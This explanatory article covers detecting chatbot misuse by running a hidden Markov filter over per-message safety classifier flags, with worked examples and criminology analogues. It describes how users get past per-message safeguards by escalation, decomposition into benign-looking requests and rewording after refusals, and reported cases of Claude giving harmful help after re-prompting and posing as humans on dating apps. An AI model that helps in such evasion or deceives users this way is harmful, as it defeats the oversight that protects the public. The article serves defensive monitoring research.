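# Hidden Markov models for detecting AI misuse that builds up over many messages

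## Per-message classifiers and misuse spread over many messages

A hidden Markov model is a statistical model that treats each observation in a sequence as noisy evidence of an unobserved condition, which can change from one step to the next. When it is used to detect AI misuse, the sequence is a user's conversation with a chatbot, the observations are a safety classifier's yes-or-no verdicts on each turn, and the unobserved condition is whether the user is pursuing something harmful.

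Companies that run large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, already screen what users send and what the models write back. Much of this screening is done one message at a time, which works reasonably well against someone who asks outright for something forbidden but badly against someone whose purpose shows only over twenty unremarkable messages. A model that carries evidence forward from one message to the next might catch some of these people. It would need very little computation because its input would be the classifier's string of ones and zeros rather than the text. How much it can catch depends on what the classifier returns and what traces misuse leaves in that output.

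### What a per-message classifier returns

A per-message classifier judges one message, or one message and its reply, without using the rest of the conversation. OpenAI's free moderation tool is one example. Given a text or an image, it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, such as violence, harassment and advice on illicit acts. Each score expresses the tool's confidence that the content belongs in that category. The tool also returns one overall true-or-false flag. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a developer can request these results along with a generated reply, and the tool then judges the user's input and the model's output separately. One turn, meaning a user's message and the reply to it, can therefore produce two flags. The simplest way to combine them is to record 1 for the turn if either flag is true and 0 if neither is.

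The same guide warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. A 1 is therefore evidence about the subject of an exchange, but the user may have received no harmful help. OpenAI also keeps upgrading the underlying model and tells developers that rules built on its scores may need recalibration. A statistical model fitted to older flags may need refitting for the same reason.

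The flag yₜ for turn t is 1 when the score sₜ is at least the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. Thresholding loses information. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, scores of 0.79 and 0.02 both become 0.

At a given threshold, a classifier's recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of benign cases it flags. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such safeguards, calls the second the false positive rate and, instead of recall, reports the share of attacks that slip past, which is one minus recall. Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 benign messages and 100 harmful ones, and flags 50 of the benign messages and 80 of the harmful ones. Its false-alarm rate is 0.5% and its recall is 80%. Raising the threshold might lower these to 0.1% and 60%. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the choice of threshold as setting a "safety margin".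 A wider margin blocks more benign requests and lets fewer harmful ones through. The company set a wider margin for cybersecurity requests on Claude Fable 5 than on its earlier models.

Rates measured per message do not apply to a detector that watches whole conversations, because its cases are conversations. Suppose the classifier with the 0.5% false-alarm rate is used to raise an alarm on any conversation with at least one flagged message. If its errors are independent, a benign conversation of 40 messages sets off the alarm with probability 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. No company could act on that many alarms, so a single flag from this kind of classifier cannot be enough to treat a conversation as misuse.

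Engineers often decide how much traffic they are willing to flag, then choose a threshold that flags that amount. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which read each reply together with what prompted it. They set thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's own traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Since nearly all of that traffic is presumably benign, these figures are close to false-alarm rates.

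Classifiers can flag much more traffic when a flag doesn't block anything. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews how the leading laboratories screen their traffic, describes cascades at Anthropic and OpenAI. A classifier that takes little compute screens everything, and a stronger one examines only what the first flags. In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic. This saves a lot of compute, but the second stage can't catch misuse in a conversation that the first stage never flags.

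Accuracy also varies with the kind of harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes accuracy over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The area is 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for advice on illicit acts and 0.725 for illicit advice that involves violence or weapons. These gaps are only a rough guide, because the measure depends partly on how common each category is in the test data and the tests date from September 2024. Still, much of the misuse that people spread over many messages consists of requests for illicit advice, which is one of this classifier's weaker categories.

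### Three ways to spread misuse out

In **escalation**, the user starts with a general request, perhaps framed as academic, and makes each request a little more specific or sensitive than the last. Over five turns, a classifier that flags only explicit requests produces the flags 0 0 0 0 1, while a more sensitive one might produce 0 1 1 1 1. If the user stops just short of the explicit request, the first classifier produces 0 0 0 0 0.

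*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested two small classifiers on 500 synthetic conversations of five turns, each of which moved from an academic question through narrower and fictional framings to an openly malicious request. One classifier, built from decision trees, flagged every conversation, in the median case by the second turn. The other, a support vector machine that relies more on particular words, caught 96% of the conversations, but mostly on the last turn. In 71% of the conversations, a user who stopped one turn earlier would have escaped it. The first classifier's early detection may not carry over to real users, because the conversations came from a fixed template whose phrases made them easy to recognize, and real users don't follow a template. The experiment still shows that the same misuse can produce quite different flags depending on the classifier, so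 a model of the flags has to be specific to one classifier.

**Decomposition.** The user splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, then assembles the answers. The parts can come in any order of severity and can be spread over several conversations. The record is typically all zeros, or zeros with a stray 1 where a part touched a sensitive subject, as in 0 0 1 0 0 0 0. A benign conversation can easily produce the same record.

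Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, gives several examples of misuse spread over many messages. An Iranian operator who was building malware and phishing pages split the projects into web-development requests that were individually benign. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent once the operator broke up the work and spread it over later, smaller sessions. If a classifier had flagged what Claude refused, the sequence of flags might have been 1 1 1 0 0 0 0, with the zeros covering the part that succeeded. A detector that quickly discounts old flags would have become less suspicious during that part. A detector that resets with each conversation would have done worse, and even one that tracked the account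 might have failed to connect the sessions, since the operator used free accounts across 16 organizations.

**Repeated attempts.** The user asks for something, gets a refusal, rewords the request and asks again. Of the three patterns this one usually leaves the most flags, for example 1 1 0 1 1 1. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), a proposal for scoring conversations without a language model, takes persistence to be the main signal of a multi-turn attack. The argument rests on a finding by Yang and colleagues that such attacks work much like drawing again and again from single-turn attacks, with the probability of success after k attempts following the curve

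S(k) = A − B·e^(−ck),

where A is the ceiling that success approaches, B sets how far below the ceiling the curve starts, and c sets how fast it climbs. With invented values of 0.8 for both A and B and 0.2 for c, success stands at about 15% after one attempt, 51% after five and 69% after ten. Trying again pays, so people who want the answer badly will try again. The inference is sound for attacks of this type. It does not extend to decomposition, where the user may never meet a refusal and has no need to persist.

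A pharmacist with a legitimate question about lethal doses will also reword it if the model keeps declining, and so produce the same run of flags, 1 1 1. The classifier may also miss the attempt that finally works, so the most harmful turn in the record could well be a 0. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused to produce a report for a Chinese security service on people the service wanted to suppress. The user prompted again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

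A user who tries thirty times to get harmful help and fails has shown harmful intent but received nothing harmful. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) points out that some datasets label such a conversation as misuse, while others count only successful attempts. The same detector can therefore have quite different recall on two datasets only because their labels differ.

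### Misuse in which no message crosses the threshold

Loosely, gradual misuse is misuse in which no single message is clearly disallowed but the conversation as a whole serves a harmful end. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) give a stricter definition that makes it measurable. They require that the conversation as a whole breaks the policy, that every turn scored alone has a score sₜ below the per-turn threshold τ, and that some scoring function with access to the history would cross its own threshold.

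The second condition is a problem for any method that uses only flags. If every score is below τ, every flag is 0, and the detector receives the same record that most benign conversations produce. It therefore cannot distinguish the misuse from those conversations. Mishra and colleagues' third condition does not help, because their scoring function may use the text of earlier turns, which a flags-only detector no longer has.

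Whether misuse counts as "gradual" depends on the threshold, so a lower threshold can sometimes help detect it. For example, a conversation with scores 0.15, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.60 has flags 0 0 0 0 0 under a blocking threshold of 0.8, which makes it gradual misuse in the strict sense. Under a second threshold of 0.3, used only for record-keeping, its flags are 0 1 1 1 1. The first stage of a cascade already generates flags like these. Each one is weak evidence, since a screen that passes on 10% of traffic flags many innocent messages, but several in a row may be stronger evidence. This requires the flag rate, the probability that a turn gets a flag, to be higher when the user is pursuing harm than when the user is not. Lowering the threshold doesn't help against a user whose every message scores just like ordinary traffic.

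Anthropic's report of September 10, 2026 describes a case close to this. A self-identified procurement manager at a design bureau in Moscow used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defense customers. The goods included several thousand space-grade solar wafers and German-made magnetometers, which the buyer sought through a distributor in China and described as intended for civilian biomedical work. Claude found intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, drafted requests for quotes in three languages, wrote tender specifications and compared prices for roughly 40 items per tender. Businesses send messages like these every day, and Anthropic says such procurement is particularly hard to detect because the requests "seem individually mundane". Their purpose became clear when read alongside the buyer's briefings to the director, which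 described how to avoid European trade controls by routing the goods through a third country.

The case is a slightly imperfect example because a classifier trained to recognize sanctions evasion might have flagged one of those briefings on its own. Anthropic's account includes no classifier scores that would settle this. It also doesn't show how common such misuse is, since Anthropic chose its cases for being notable. But it does show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, with a user who had real suppliers and orders.

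Some misuse is even harder to detect. Anthropic also describes a network of dating apps on which Claude played invented people in about 2.36 million messages over two weeks, while the apps told their customers that everyone was human. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no exchange revealed the deception, so even a careful reader of a full conversation might have missed it. Other users divide their work among companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people behind such activity may use different AI models at different points, in which case each provider has only part of the sequence.

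A hidden Markov model could help in the range between these cases and the user who asks outright, where misuse raises the flag rate but no single flag is enough to act on. The model uses only the flags up to the present turn, y₁, y₂, …, yₜ, to estimate the probability that the user is pursuing something harmful. A company could then raise an alarm when that probability is high enough. The question is whether this would catch misuse that single flags miss without accusing more innocent users.

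## The latent Markov model for yes-or-no observations

A latent Markov model represents a conversation as a sequence of flags y₁, y₂, …, y_T, which the company can see, and a sequence of latent (hidden) states x₁, x₂, …, x_T, one for each turn, which nobody can see. In the simplest version for misuse detection, each state is either ordinary (O) or risky (R). The states form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next value depends only on the present one.

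### The model and its two assumptions

The model needs initial probabilities for the state on the first turn, a matrix of transition probabilities for moving between states from one turn to the next, and a flag rate for each state. With two states and one flag per turn, this comes to five numbers. A running example, with invented values:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the first turn is risky | π(R) | 0.01 |
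| Transition probability, ordinary to risky | a(O,R) | 0.02 |
| Transition probability, risky to ordinary | a(R,O) | 0.05 |
| Flag rate in the ordinary state | b(1\|O) | 0.05 |
| Flag rate in the risky state | b(1\|R) | 0.40 |

The remaining probabilities follow by subtraction from 1. For example, an ordinary user stays ordinary with probability 0.98, and a risky turn gets no flag with probability 0.60. A flag rate of 0.05 on ordinary turns would be far too high for a classifier that blocks replies, but it is plausible for a lower threshold used only for record-keeping.

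The joint probability of a particular sequence of states and a particular sequence of flags is

P(x₁,…,x_T, y₁,…,y_T) = π(x₁) · b(y₁|x₁) · ∏ a(xₜ₋₁, xₜ) · b(yₜ|xₜ),

where the product runs from t = 2 to T. Take the flags 0 1 1. If the user was ordinary on the first turn and risky on the next two, the formula gives 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.40, or about 0.0029. If the user was ordinary throughout, it gives about 0.0023. A change of state is therefore a slightly better explanation of these flags than two false alarms in a row. Adding up all eight possible state sequences gives 0.0064, the total probability of seeing 0 1 1. A conversation of 40 turns has more than a trillion state sequences, but nobody has to list them, because a recursion that moves forward one turn at a time gives the same total.

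The formula has this simple form because of two assumptions. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present one. A user who just turned risky and a user who has been risky for thirty turns both have a 5% chance of returning to ordinary on the next turn. The local independence assumption is that the flags are independent of each other once the states are known. If you knew that the present turn was risky, the earlier flags would add nothing to your estimate of whether this turn gets a flag. Flags can still come in runs, but only because the states persist.

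*An overview of latent Markov models for longitudinal categorical data* (Bartolucci, Farcomeni and Pennoni, 2010) describes the Markov assumption as "seldom found to be restrictive". However, most of the applications it reviews are surveys and official records with months or years between observations, so they are weak evidence that the assumption holds for messages a user sends seconds apart, often in direct reaction to the last reply. Local independence is also doubtful for chat, because one recurring sensitive word can set off the classifier on every turn.

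### From one long series to many short histories

One of the model's two origins is Wiggins's 1955 doctoral thesis, which proposed an early version with one observation per occasion and the same transition probabilities throughout. He treated an observed change as a mixture of true change and measurement error. Likewise, when a classifier's flag goes from 0 to 1, either the user has changed or the classifier has made a mistake.

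Mathematicians developed the general theory in the following decade. Baum and Petrie (1966) studied how to estimate such models from data in *Statistical Inference for Probabilistic Functions of Finite State Markov Chains*, and Baum and colleagues published efficient recursions for doing so in 1970. Welch (2003) described the mathematics the group developed at the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, some of which stayed confidential for years.

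The name "hidden Markov model" is usually used for one long series, such as a recording of speech, and "latent Markov model" for many short histories. The assumptions are the same, but *Latent Markov models* (Bartolucci, Farcomeni and Pennoni, 2012) explains that estimates from a single series improve as the series gets longer, while estimates from many histories improve as the number of subjects grows, even if each history stays short. *LMest* (Bartolucci, Farcomeni and colleagues, 2015), a guide to software for fitting these models, gives the typical length of a history as no more than ten occasions.

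Conversations are this second kind of data. Five flags from one conversation are too few to estimate how often users turn risky, but a million such conversations together provide much more information. Pooling them works only if the same five parameters govern every conversation, so that a teenager's homework session and a security engineer's working day are draws from the same process. This is a strong assumption, and the simplest model requires it.

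Conversations also differ in length, but this is a smaller problem. *Latent Markov model for longitudinal binary data* (Bartolucci, Lupparelli and Montanari, 2009) fitted a latent Markov model to data on 1,093 nursing home residents in the Italian region of Umbria. Staff had filled in a questionnaire about each resident between 1 and 20 times, and the model handled the unequal histories without trouble. A conversation's length may be informative, though, because a user may leave after getting what they wanted, and the basic model ignores this.

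### Criminal convictions as strings of ones and zeros

Criminologists have used the model for a problem much like misuse detection. In an early application, *Latent Markov modeling of recidivism data*, Bijleveld and Mooijaart (2003) examined juveniles' prosecution careers using one variable per period. Bartolucci, Pennoni and Francis (2007) extended the approach to many kinds of offence at once in *A latent Markov model for detecting pattern of criminal activity*.

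The researchers studied the conviction histories of people born in England and Wales in 1953, from age 10, the age of criminal responsibility, to the end of 1993. They divided each history into six age bands, one for ages 10 to 15 and five of five years each, up to age 40. They sorted the offences into ten groups, such as violence against the person, burglary, fraud and forgery, and drug offences. For each group in each band, they recorded a 1 if the person had a conviction and a 0 otherwise, so each history became 60 ones and zeros.

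The researchers also added people without convictions to represent the whole population. This greatly affects the results, because the Home Office's *Offenders Index Cohort Data, 1953-1997* estimates that only 34% of men and 8% of women had at least one conviction for a more serious offence before the age of forty. Similarly, a company that fitted its model only to conversations with at least one flag would greatly overestimate how common the risky state is.

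They fitted the model with the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating the hidden states and re-estimating the parameters. The final version had five latent classes, which the researchers named after the types of conviction common in each. Besides non-offenders, there were violent offenders, incidental offenders, a class convicted mainly of theft and fraud, and a "high frequency and varied" class with many convictions of different kinds. Men and women had different initial probabilities but shared the same transition probabilities. A single transition matrix for all ages fitted considerably worse than two, one for the step from the first age band to the second and another for every later step.

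The fitted classes behaved plausibly. Bartolucci and colleagues report in their 2010 overview that 32% of men were incidental offenders at ages 16 to 20, and 7% were violent offenders. After that, non-offenders were very unlikely to become offenders, while violent offenders and theft and fraud offenders were likely to stop offending. High frequency and varied offenders, who were mostly men, tended to stay in that class.

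A conviction is an imperfect flag for an offence. In *Changing crime-mix patterns of offending over the life course*, Elliott, Francis and colleagues apply the same method to English and Dutch records and point out that some people who appear to start offending as adults may have offended earlier without being detected. The English records also leave out many minor offences. Similarly, a 0 from a safety classifier can mean that there was no misuse or that the classifier missed it.

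The study shows that the model can find sensible patterns in sparse strings of ones and zeros. It is weaker evidence for live detection, because the researchers analyzed complete histories and never had to decide whether to raise an alarm while a record was still incomplete.

Its parts correspond to those of a conversation as follows:

| Part of the model | Convictions study | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
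| One history | A person | A conversation, or all of an account's conversations in order |
| Time step | An age band | A turn |
| Observation | Ten yes-or-no values | One flag |
| Hidden state | One of five classes of offending | Ordinary or risky |
| Transition matrices | Two, depending on age | One |

The model counts each turn as one step, whether the user replies within seconds or after three weeks. Joining an account's conversations into one history would help detect people who spread a task over several sessions, but the 5% chance of leaving the risky state would then be the same after a pause of a few seconds as after a month. An engineer could give the first turn of each session its own transition matrix, much as the criminologists did for the first change of age band.

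The model could also use several yes-or-no observations per turn. The convictions model had ten conviction rates per state, and a chat model could have separate flag rates for the user's message and the reply, or for each category of harm. The mathematics barely changes, but the model then assumes that the flags within a turn are independent given the state. This is implausible for a question and its answer, since they are usually about the same thing.

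### Intent, risk and the statistical state

Calling a state "risky" can confuse intent, risk, and the statistical state. Intent is what the user wants. Risk is what the conversation could enable, which depends on the AI's replies as well as on the user. The statistical state comes from whatever division of the turns best explains the flags.

Harmful intent, risk and flags often don't occur together. A user whose requests are all refused may have harmful intent, but the conversation carries little risk. A novelist who gets a realistic poisoning scene has no harmful intent, yet the text might help someone else do harm. A content moderator who pastes in abusive posts for translation may trigger flags on half the turns with neither harmful intent nor much risk. The Moscow procurement manager in Anthropic's report had a harmful purpose and received real help with it, in messages that would probably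 have drawn few flags.

The fitting procedure uses only the flags. It finds one state in which flags are frequent and another in which they are rare, whatever the cause. If the strongest pattern in a company's traffic is that medical and security conversations draw more flags than others, the "risky" state may indicate that a conversation is about medicine or security. The procedure returns the two states in arbitrary order, and the analyst labels the one with the higher flag rate "risky".

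Criminologists have interpreted their hidden variable in more than one way. In *A class of multivariate latent Markov models for clustering patterns of criminal activity*, Bartolucci and Pennoni (2005) described it as a person's tendency to commit crimes, which is close to intent. In the 2012 review, Bartolucci and colleagues treated the states in the same application as clusters of people with the same criminal behavior. According to the 2010 overview, a hidden process may represent a real trait or serve "just as a parsimonious device" for describing the data. All of these interpretations give the same likelihood, so we can't use the model's fit to determine which one is right.

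Even the number of states depends partly on the data set. Elliott and colleagues note that these methods tend to detect more groups in larger samples, so they cut their English sample to 2,222 people to match the Dutch one. Their selection criterion then favored five states for England and Wales and six for the Netherlands, but they used five for both to compare the countries. They warn that their names for the states only indicate the mix of offences.

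The questions in the nursing-home study concerned memory, eating, moving and ulcers, and Bartolucci and colleagues required every limitation to be at least as probable in each later state as in the one before. Those states can reasonably be called levels of health because every question was about health. The same constraint on a chat model would guarantee only that "risky" means "more likely to be flagged". To find out whether it also means harmful intent or real risk, a company would need people to read conversations from both states, including many with few flags.

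### Can a user leave the risky state?

In the running example, risky users return to the ordinary state with probability 0.05 on each turn, so a risky spell lasts 20 turns on average. This suits someone who drifts into a sensitive subject and out again, but it fits decomposition less well. In a case like the Iranian operator's, a model that allows this return would tend to classify the quiet stretch after the openly malicious requests as ordinary, as if the user's intent had changed.

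An alternative is to set the probability of return to zero. Psychologists have used such a model for stages of child development, on the theory that children never go back to an earlier stage. In a chat model without return, "risky" means that misuse has begun, which is arguably what an alarm should report. The estimated probability of the risky state can still fall after a run of zeros, because the zeros are evidence that the user never entered it.

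The drawback is that risk builds up with each turn. With the other numbers unchanged, and before considering any flags, 33% of users would be in the risky state by turn 20 and 87% by turn 100. If users can leave the risky state, the share is 22% at turn 20 and levels off at about 29%. These figures are far too high for a public chatbot. The example uses a transition probability of 0.02 to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, but a real service would need a much smaller one.

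Statisticians can test whether the probability of return is zero by comparing how well the two versions fit. The usual chi-squared test needs an adjustment because zero lies at the edge of the possible values. In the simplest case in Bartolucci and colleagues' 2010 overview, a single number governs every transition. The test statistic then follows an even mixture of zero and a chi-squared distribution, which lowers the 5% cutoff from 3.84 to 2.71. But the test only shows which version better fits the flags. When a user hides a malicious project in harmless pieces, the flags stop while the misuse continues, and the test will favor the version that allows return.

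A mixed latent Markov model gives each user a fixed type in addition to a changing state. One type might enter the risky state rarely and leave it quickly, while another enters it often and stays. The flag rates still depend only on the state. In Goodman's related mover-stayer model of 1961, part of the population never changes state. If 99% of users never left the ordinary state, the probability of the risky state before taking any flags into account could never exceed 1%, however long the conversation. This removes the build-up of that probability with length and comes closer to the common-sense view that most people would never become misusers.

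The fixed types in a fitted model may not correspond to good and bad users, as an example in Bartolucci and colleagues' software guide shows. They fitted two types and two states to simulated conviction histories of 4,800 women. The probability of a theft conviction per age band was 0.55 in one state and 0.02 in the other. About 22% of the women belonged to a type that always started in the low-crime state, entered the high-crime state with probability 0.15 and left it with probability 0.64. Of the remaining 78%, about 9% started in the high-crime state and left it more slowly, and practically nobody entered it later. Bartolucci and colleagues interpret the smaller group as having a stronger tendency to improve. But they had simulated the data from the estimates of the 2007 study, whose model had five states and no fixed types, so the two types presumably reflect patterns that two states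 are too few to represent. A model fitted to chats with too few states could likewise produce a type that looks like malicious users even if users have no fixed types.

The mixed model also has more parameters to estimate. With one flag per turn, two types and two states, it has nine, compared with five for the running example and four for the version without return. Conversations of three turns can produce only eight different strings of flags. The shares of these strings must add up to one, so they supply only seven independent frequencies, which is too few to estimate nine parameters. To fit the model, a company would need longer conversations or several from each account.

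## Updating the risk probability after each message

Once a company has values for the five parameters, it can compute the probability that a user is in the risky state now, given all the flags so far. Statisticians call this filtering, and the result after turn t is the filtered probability pₜ.

### Predict, then correct

Filtering repeats two steps on every turn. The prediction step carries the last result forward, before the new flag comes in. A user who is risky on turn t either was risky already and stayed so, or was ordinary and changed. The predicted probability qₜ is therefore

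qₜ = a(R,R)·pₜ₋₁ + a(O,R)·(1 − pₜ₋₁),

which in the running example is 0.95·pₜ₋₁ + 0.02·(1 − pₜ₋₁), or 0.02 + 0.93·pₜ₋₁. On the first turn there is nothing to carry forward, so q₁ is the initial probability, 0.01.

The correction step then applies Bayes' rule to the new flag:

pₜ = b(yₜ|R)·qₜ / Zₜ, where Zₜ = b(yₜ|R)·qₜ + b(yₜ|O)·(1 − qₜ).

Zₜ is the probability of getting this flag after the earlier ones, and dividing by it makes the probabilities of the two states add up to 1.

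The Markov assumption lets the prediction step ignore how long the user has been risky, and local independence lets the correction step use the same flag rates on every turn. Under these two assumptions, pₜ₋₁ contains everything in the earlier flags that matters for the next turn, so the company has to store only one number per conversation and can update it with a few multiplications.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, present the same recursion without the division and call it the "forward algorithm". For N states and T turns, the number of operations grows in proportion to N²T, whereas listing every path would mean listing Nᵀ of them. Without the division, the numbers shrink with each turn until a computer rounds them to zero. Dividing prevents this and loses no information, because the product of the Zₜ is the total probability of the flags. For the flags 0 1 1, that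 product is 0.9465 × 0.0591 × 0.1141 ≈ 0.0064, which matches the sum over all eight paths.

The correction is easier to follow in odds, meaning the probability of the risky state divided by the probability of the ordinary one:

pₜ/(1 − pₜ) = [qₜ/(1 − qₜ)] × [b(yₜ|R)/b(yₜ|O)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is in the risky state than in the ordinary one. A flag multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.05, or 8. An unflagged turn multiplies them by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. Without the prediction step, between four and five unflagged turns would cancel one flag.

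Engineers already use this recursion to infer intentions in real time. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering approach* (2026) treats a driver's intention as the hidden state and updates its probability as measurements arrive. Each observation in that paper is a vector of measurements, but a misuse filter receives only one bit per turn, so it will usually need several turns to produce a confident estimate.

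### Eight turns, step by step

Suppose a conversation produces the flags 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 1. With the running example's parameters, the filter gives:

| Turn | Flag | Predicted probability | Odds after correction | Filtered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.293 | 0.227 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.231 | 0.190 | 0.159 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.168 | 1.618 | 0.618 |
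| 6 | 1 | 0.595 | 11.74 | 0.922 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.877 | 4.503 | 0.818 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.781 | 28.53 | 0.966 |

The flag on turn 3 multiplies the odds by eight, but they were so small beforehand that the probability only reaches 0.227. The flag on turn 5 is no stronger as evidence, but it raises the probability past one half because the predicted probability was already higher. On turn 7 the probability falls from 0.922 to 0.818. Almost half of that fall comes from the prediction step, which allows for the chance that the user has gone back to ordinary requests.

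That allowance also keeps the probability from reaching 0 or 1. If every turn had a flag, the probability would level off at 0.993. If no turn did, it would settle near 0.03 within about ten turns. *Hidden Markov models for stochastic thermodynamics* (Bechhoefer, 2015) describes the same ceiling in a noisier example, where the state changes with probability 0.2 at each step and 30% of observations are wrong. There the probability never rises above about 0.85, however many identical observations come in a row.

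A long clean record therefore doesn't protect a user much. Someone with a thousand unflagged turns has the same probability, 0.03, as someone with ten. For either of them, one flag raises it to 0.30, a second in a row to 0.77 and a third to 0.96. Bechhoefer notes that a string of wrong observations can fool the filter, and here three false flags in succession would be enough. If 5% of ordinary turns are flagged and the errors are independent, any given three ordinary turns will all be flagged about once in 8,000 times, which a large service would see often.

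### Strict and loose thresholds

A single-message classifier typically compares its score for each turn of a conversation with a fixed cutoff, such as 0.5 (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026, *Conf-Guard*). The cutoff has to be high if one flag stops the conversation, but a company that adds up flags can use a lower one.

To see how much this gains, take conversations of eight turns in which the user stays in one state throughout. The rates are again invented. A strict classifier flags 0.1% of ordinary turns and 2% of risky ones. A loose classifier has the running example's rates of 5% and 40%. With independent flags and a flag rate r, the probability of at least h flags in n turns is

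Σ C(n,k)·rᵏ·(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = h to n,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k turns out of n. This gives:

| Classifier and alarm rule | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, any flag | 15% | 0.8% |
| Loose, any flag | 98% | 34% |
| Loose, at least two flags | 89% | 5.7% |
| Loose, at least three flags | 68% | 0.6% |
| Loose, at least four flags | 41% | 0.04% |

A company that stopped a conversation at the first flag from the loose classifier would stop a third of its benign conversations. If it waits for three flags, it catches more than four times as many risky conversations as it would with the strict classifier and raises slightly fewer false alarms.

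A strict flag is stronger evidence than a loose one, with a likelihood ratio of 20 compared with 8, but strict flags are rare even in misuse. Eight risky turns produce an average of 0.16 strict flags and 3.2 loose ones. A fairer comparison is the average amount that one risky turn adds to the natural logarithm of the odds, whether or not the turn is flagged. This is 0.04 for the strict classifier and 0.56 for the loose one, so a loosely screened turn carries more than thirteen times as much evidence, though that evidence is usable only when added up across turns.

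Radar engineers found the same thing decades ago. In binary integration, a radar sends out a train of pulses, records each faint return as 1 or 0, and reports a target if there are enough ones. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, the designer must choose two thresholds, one for the strength of a single return and another for the number of ones. A company that counts flags must also choose two thresholds, and it should choose them together because a classifier threshold that is best for blocking single messages will usually be too strict for counting.

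*The Binary Detector*, a chapter in a radar textbook, describes the performance of a radar that reduces each return to one bit as only slightly poorer than that of the ideal method. According to the documentation of MathWorks, which sells radar design software, the loss from a nearly optimal count is below 1.5 decibels for trains of 5 to 700 pulses. With a loss of 1.5 decibels, a target would need to return about 40% more power to be equally easy to detect. The figure assumes that the target's echo stays steady, much like the user in the table who never changes state. This is encouraging for flags, but a classifier's mistakes on one conversation may be far more alike than radar noise is from pulse to pulse.

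*Peak + Accumulation* also provides some evidence from chat. It scored conversations using phrases that tend to occur in attacks, with a formula that gives extra weight to the share of turns that match. Raising this weight from 0.375 to 0.400 increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false-alarm rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. The size of the recall gain means little, because many of the synthetic attacks had the same weak score on every turn, so they all crossed the cutoff together. The small rise in false alarms is more informative, since nearly all of the benign conversations came from real users. But the formula caught none of the attacks in two other collections, where the wording was innocuous throughout.

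### What the filter adds to a count

In the eight-turn comparison, the filter has no advantage over a count. If the user stays in one state, k flags in eight turns have a combined likelihood ratio of 8ᵏ × 0.63⁸⁻ᵏ, which depends only on k. The Neyman–Pearson lemma then implies that no other rule using these flags can have higher recall than a count at the same false-alarm rate. A company whose conversations were all short and all of one kind could use a count instead of the filter.

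Real conversations vary in length, and users can change partway through. An alarm that goes off at three flags has a false-alarm rate of 0.6% over eight ordinary turns but 32% over forty. The company could count only the last eight turns, but then each flag would keep its full weight for eight turns and lose it all on the ninth. The filter reduces the weight of old flags gradually, at a rate set by the transition probabilities.

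The probability also depends on the order of the flags. The eight-turn example has four flags and ends at 0.966. If the same four flags come on the last four turns (0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1), the probability ends at 0.987, and if they come on the first four (1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0), it ends at 0.504. This is sensible if the question is whether the user is risky *now*, because a user whose messages were flagged several times and then not flagged for a while may well no longer be risky.

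The same behavior is a weakness when detecting decomposition. On the flags 1 1 1 0 0 0 0, a plausible record for the Iranian operator in Anthropic's report, the filtered probability reaches 0.86 on turn 3 and falls to 0.35 by turn 7, as the harmful project begins. Even with the probability of return set to zero, it falls to 0.55. A company worried about such users should act when the probability first crosses the threshold, and keep the alarm on even if the probability later falls.

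Bechhoefer tested the value of memory by comparing a filter with a rule that used only the latest observation, in a model of a device that extracts energy from a fluctuating particle. Memory helped most at intermediate levels of noise, because the latest observation was enough when observations were almost perfect, and past observations carried no information when they were pure noise. For memory to help, each state also had to last for several observations. The running example meets both conditions, since its flags are informative but often wrong and its risky spells last 20 turns on average. A user who makes one harmful request in an otherwise ordinary conversation does not meet the second condition.

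The filter's other advantage is that it outputs a probability, which a company can use to weigh the harm of stopping an ordinary user (F) against the harm of letting a risky turn through (L). Stopping the user is better when pₜ·L is greater than (1 − pₜ)·F. If F and L are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and the alarm in the eight-turn example is raised on turn 5. If stopping an ordinary user is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9 and the alarm is raised on turn 6. If the model is right, at least 90% of the users who cross that threshold are in the risky state when they do, even though the filter can raise the alarm on any turn.

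But the probability is accurate only if the parameters are. Suppose risky users are rarer, with an initial probability of 0.0001 and a transition probability from ordinary to risky of 0.0002, each a hundredth of its value in the running example. After the same eight flags, the risk probability would be 0.35, but a company that wrongly used the running example's values would calculate 0.97.

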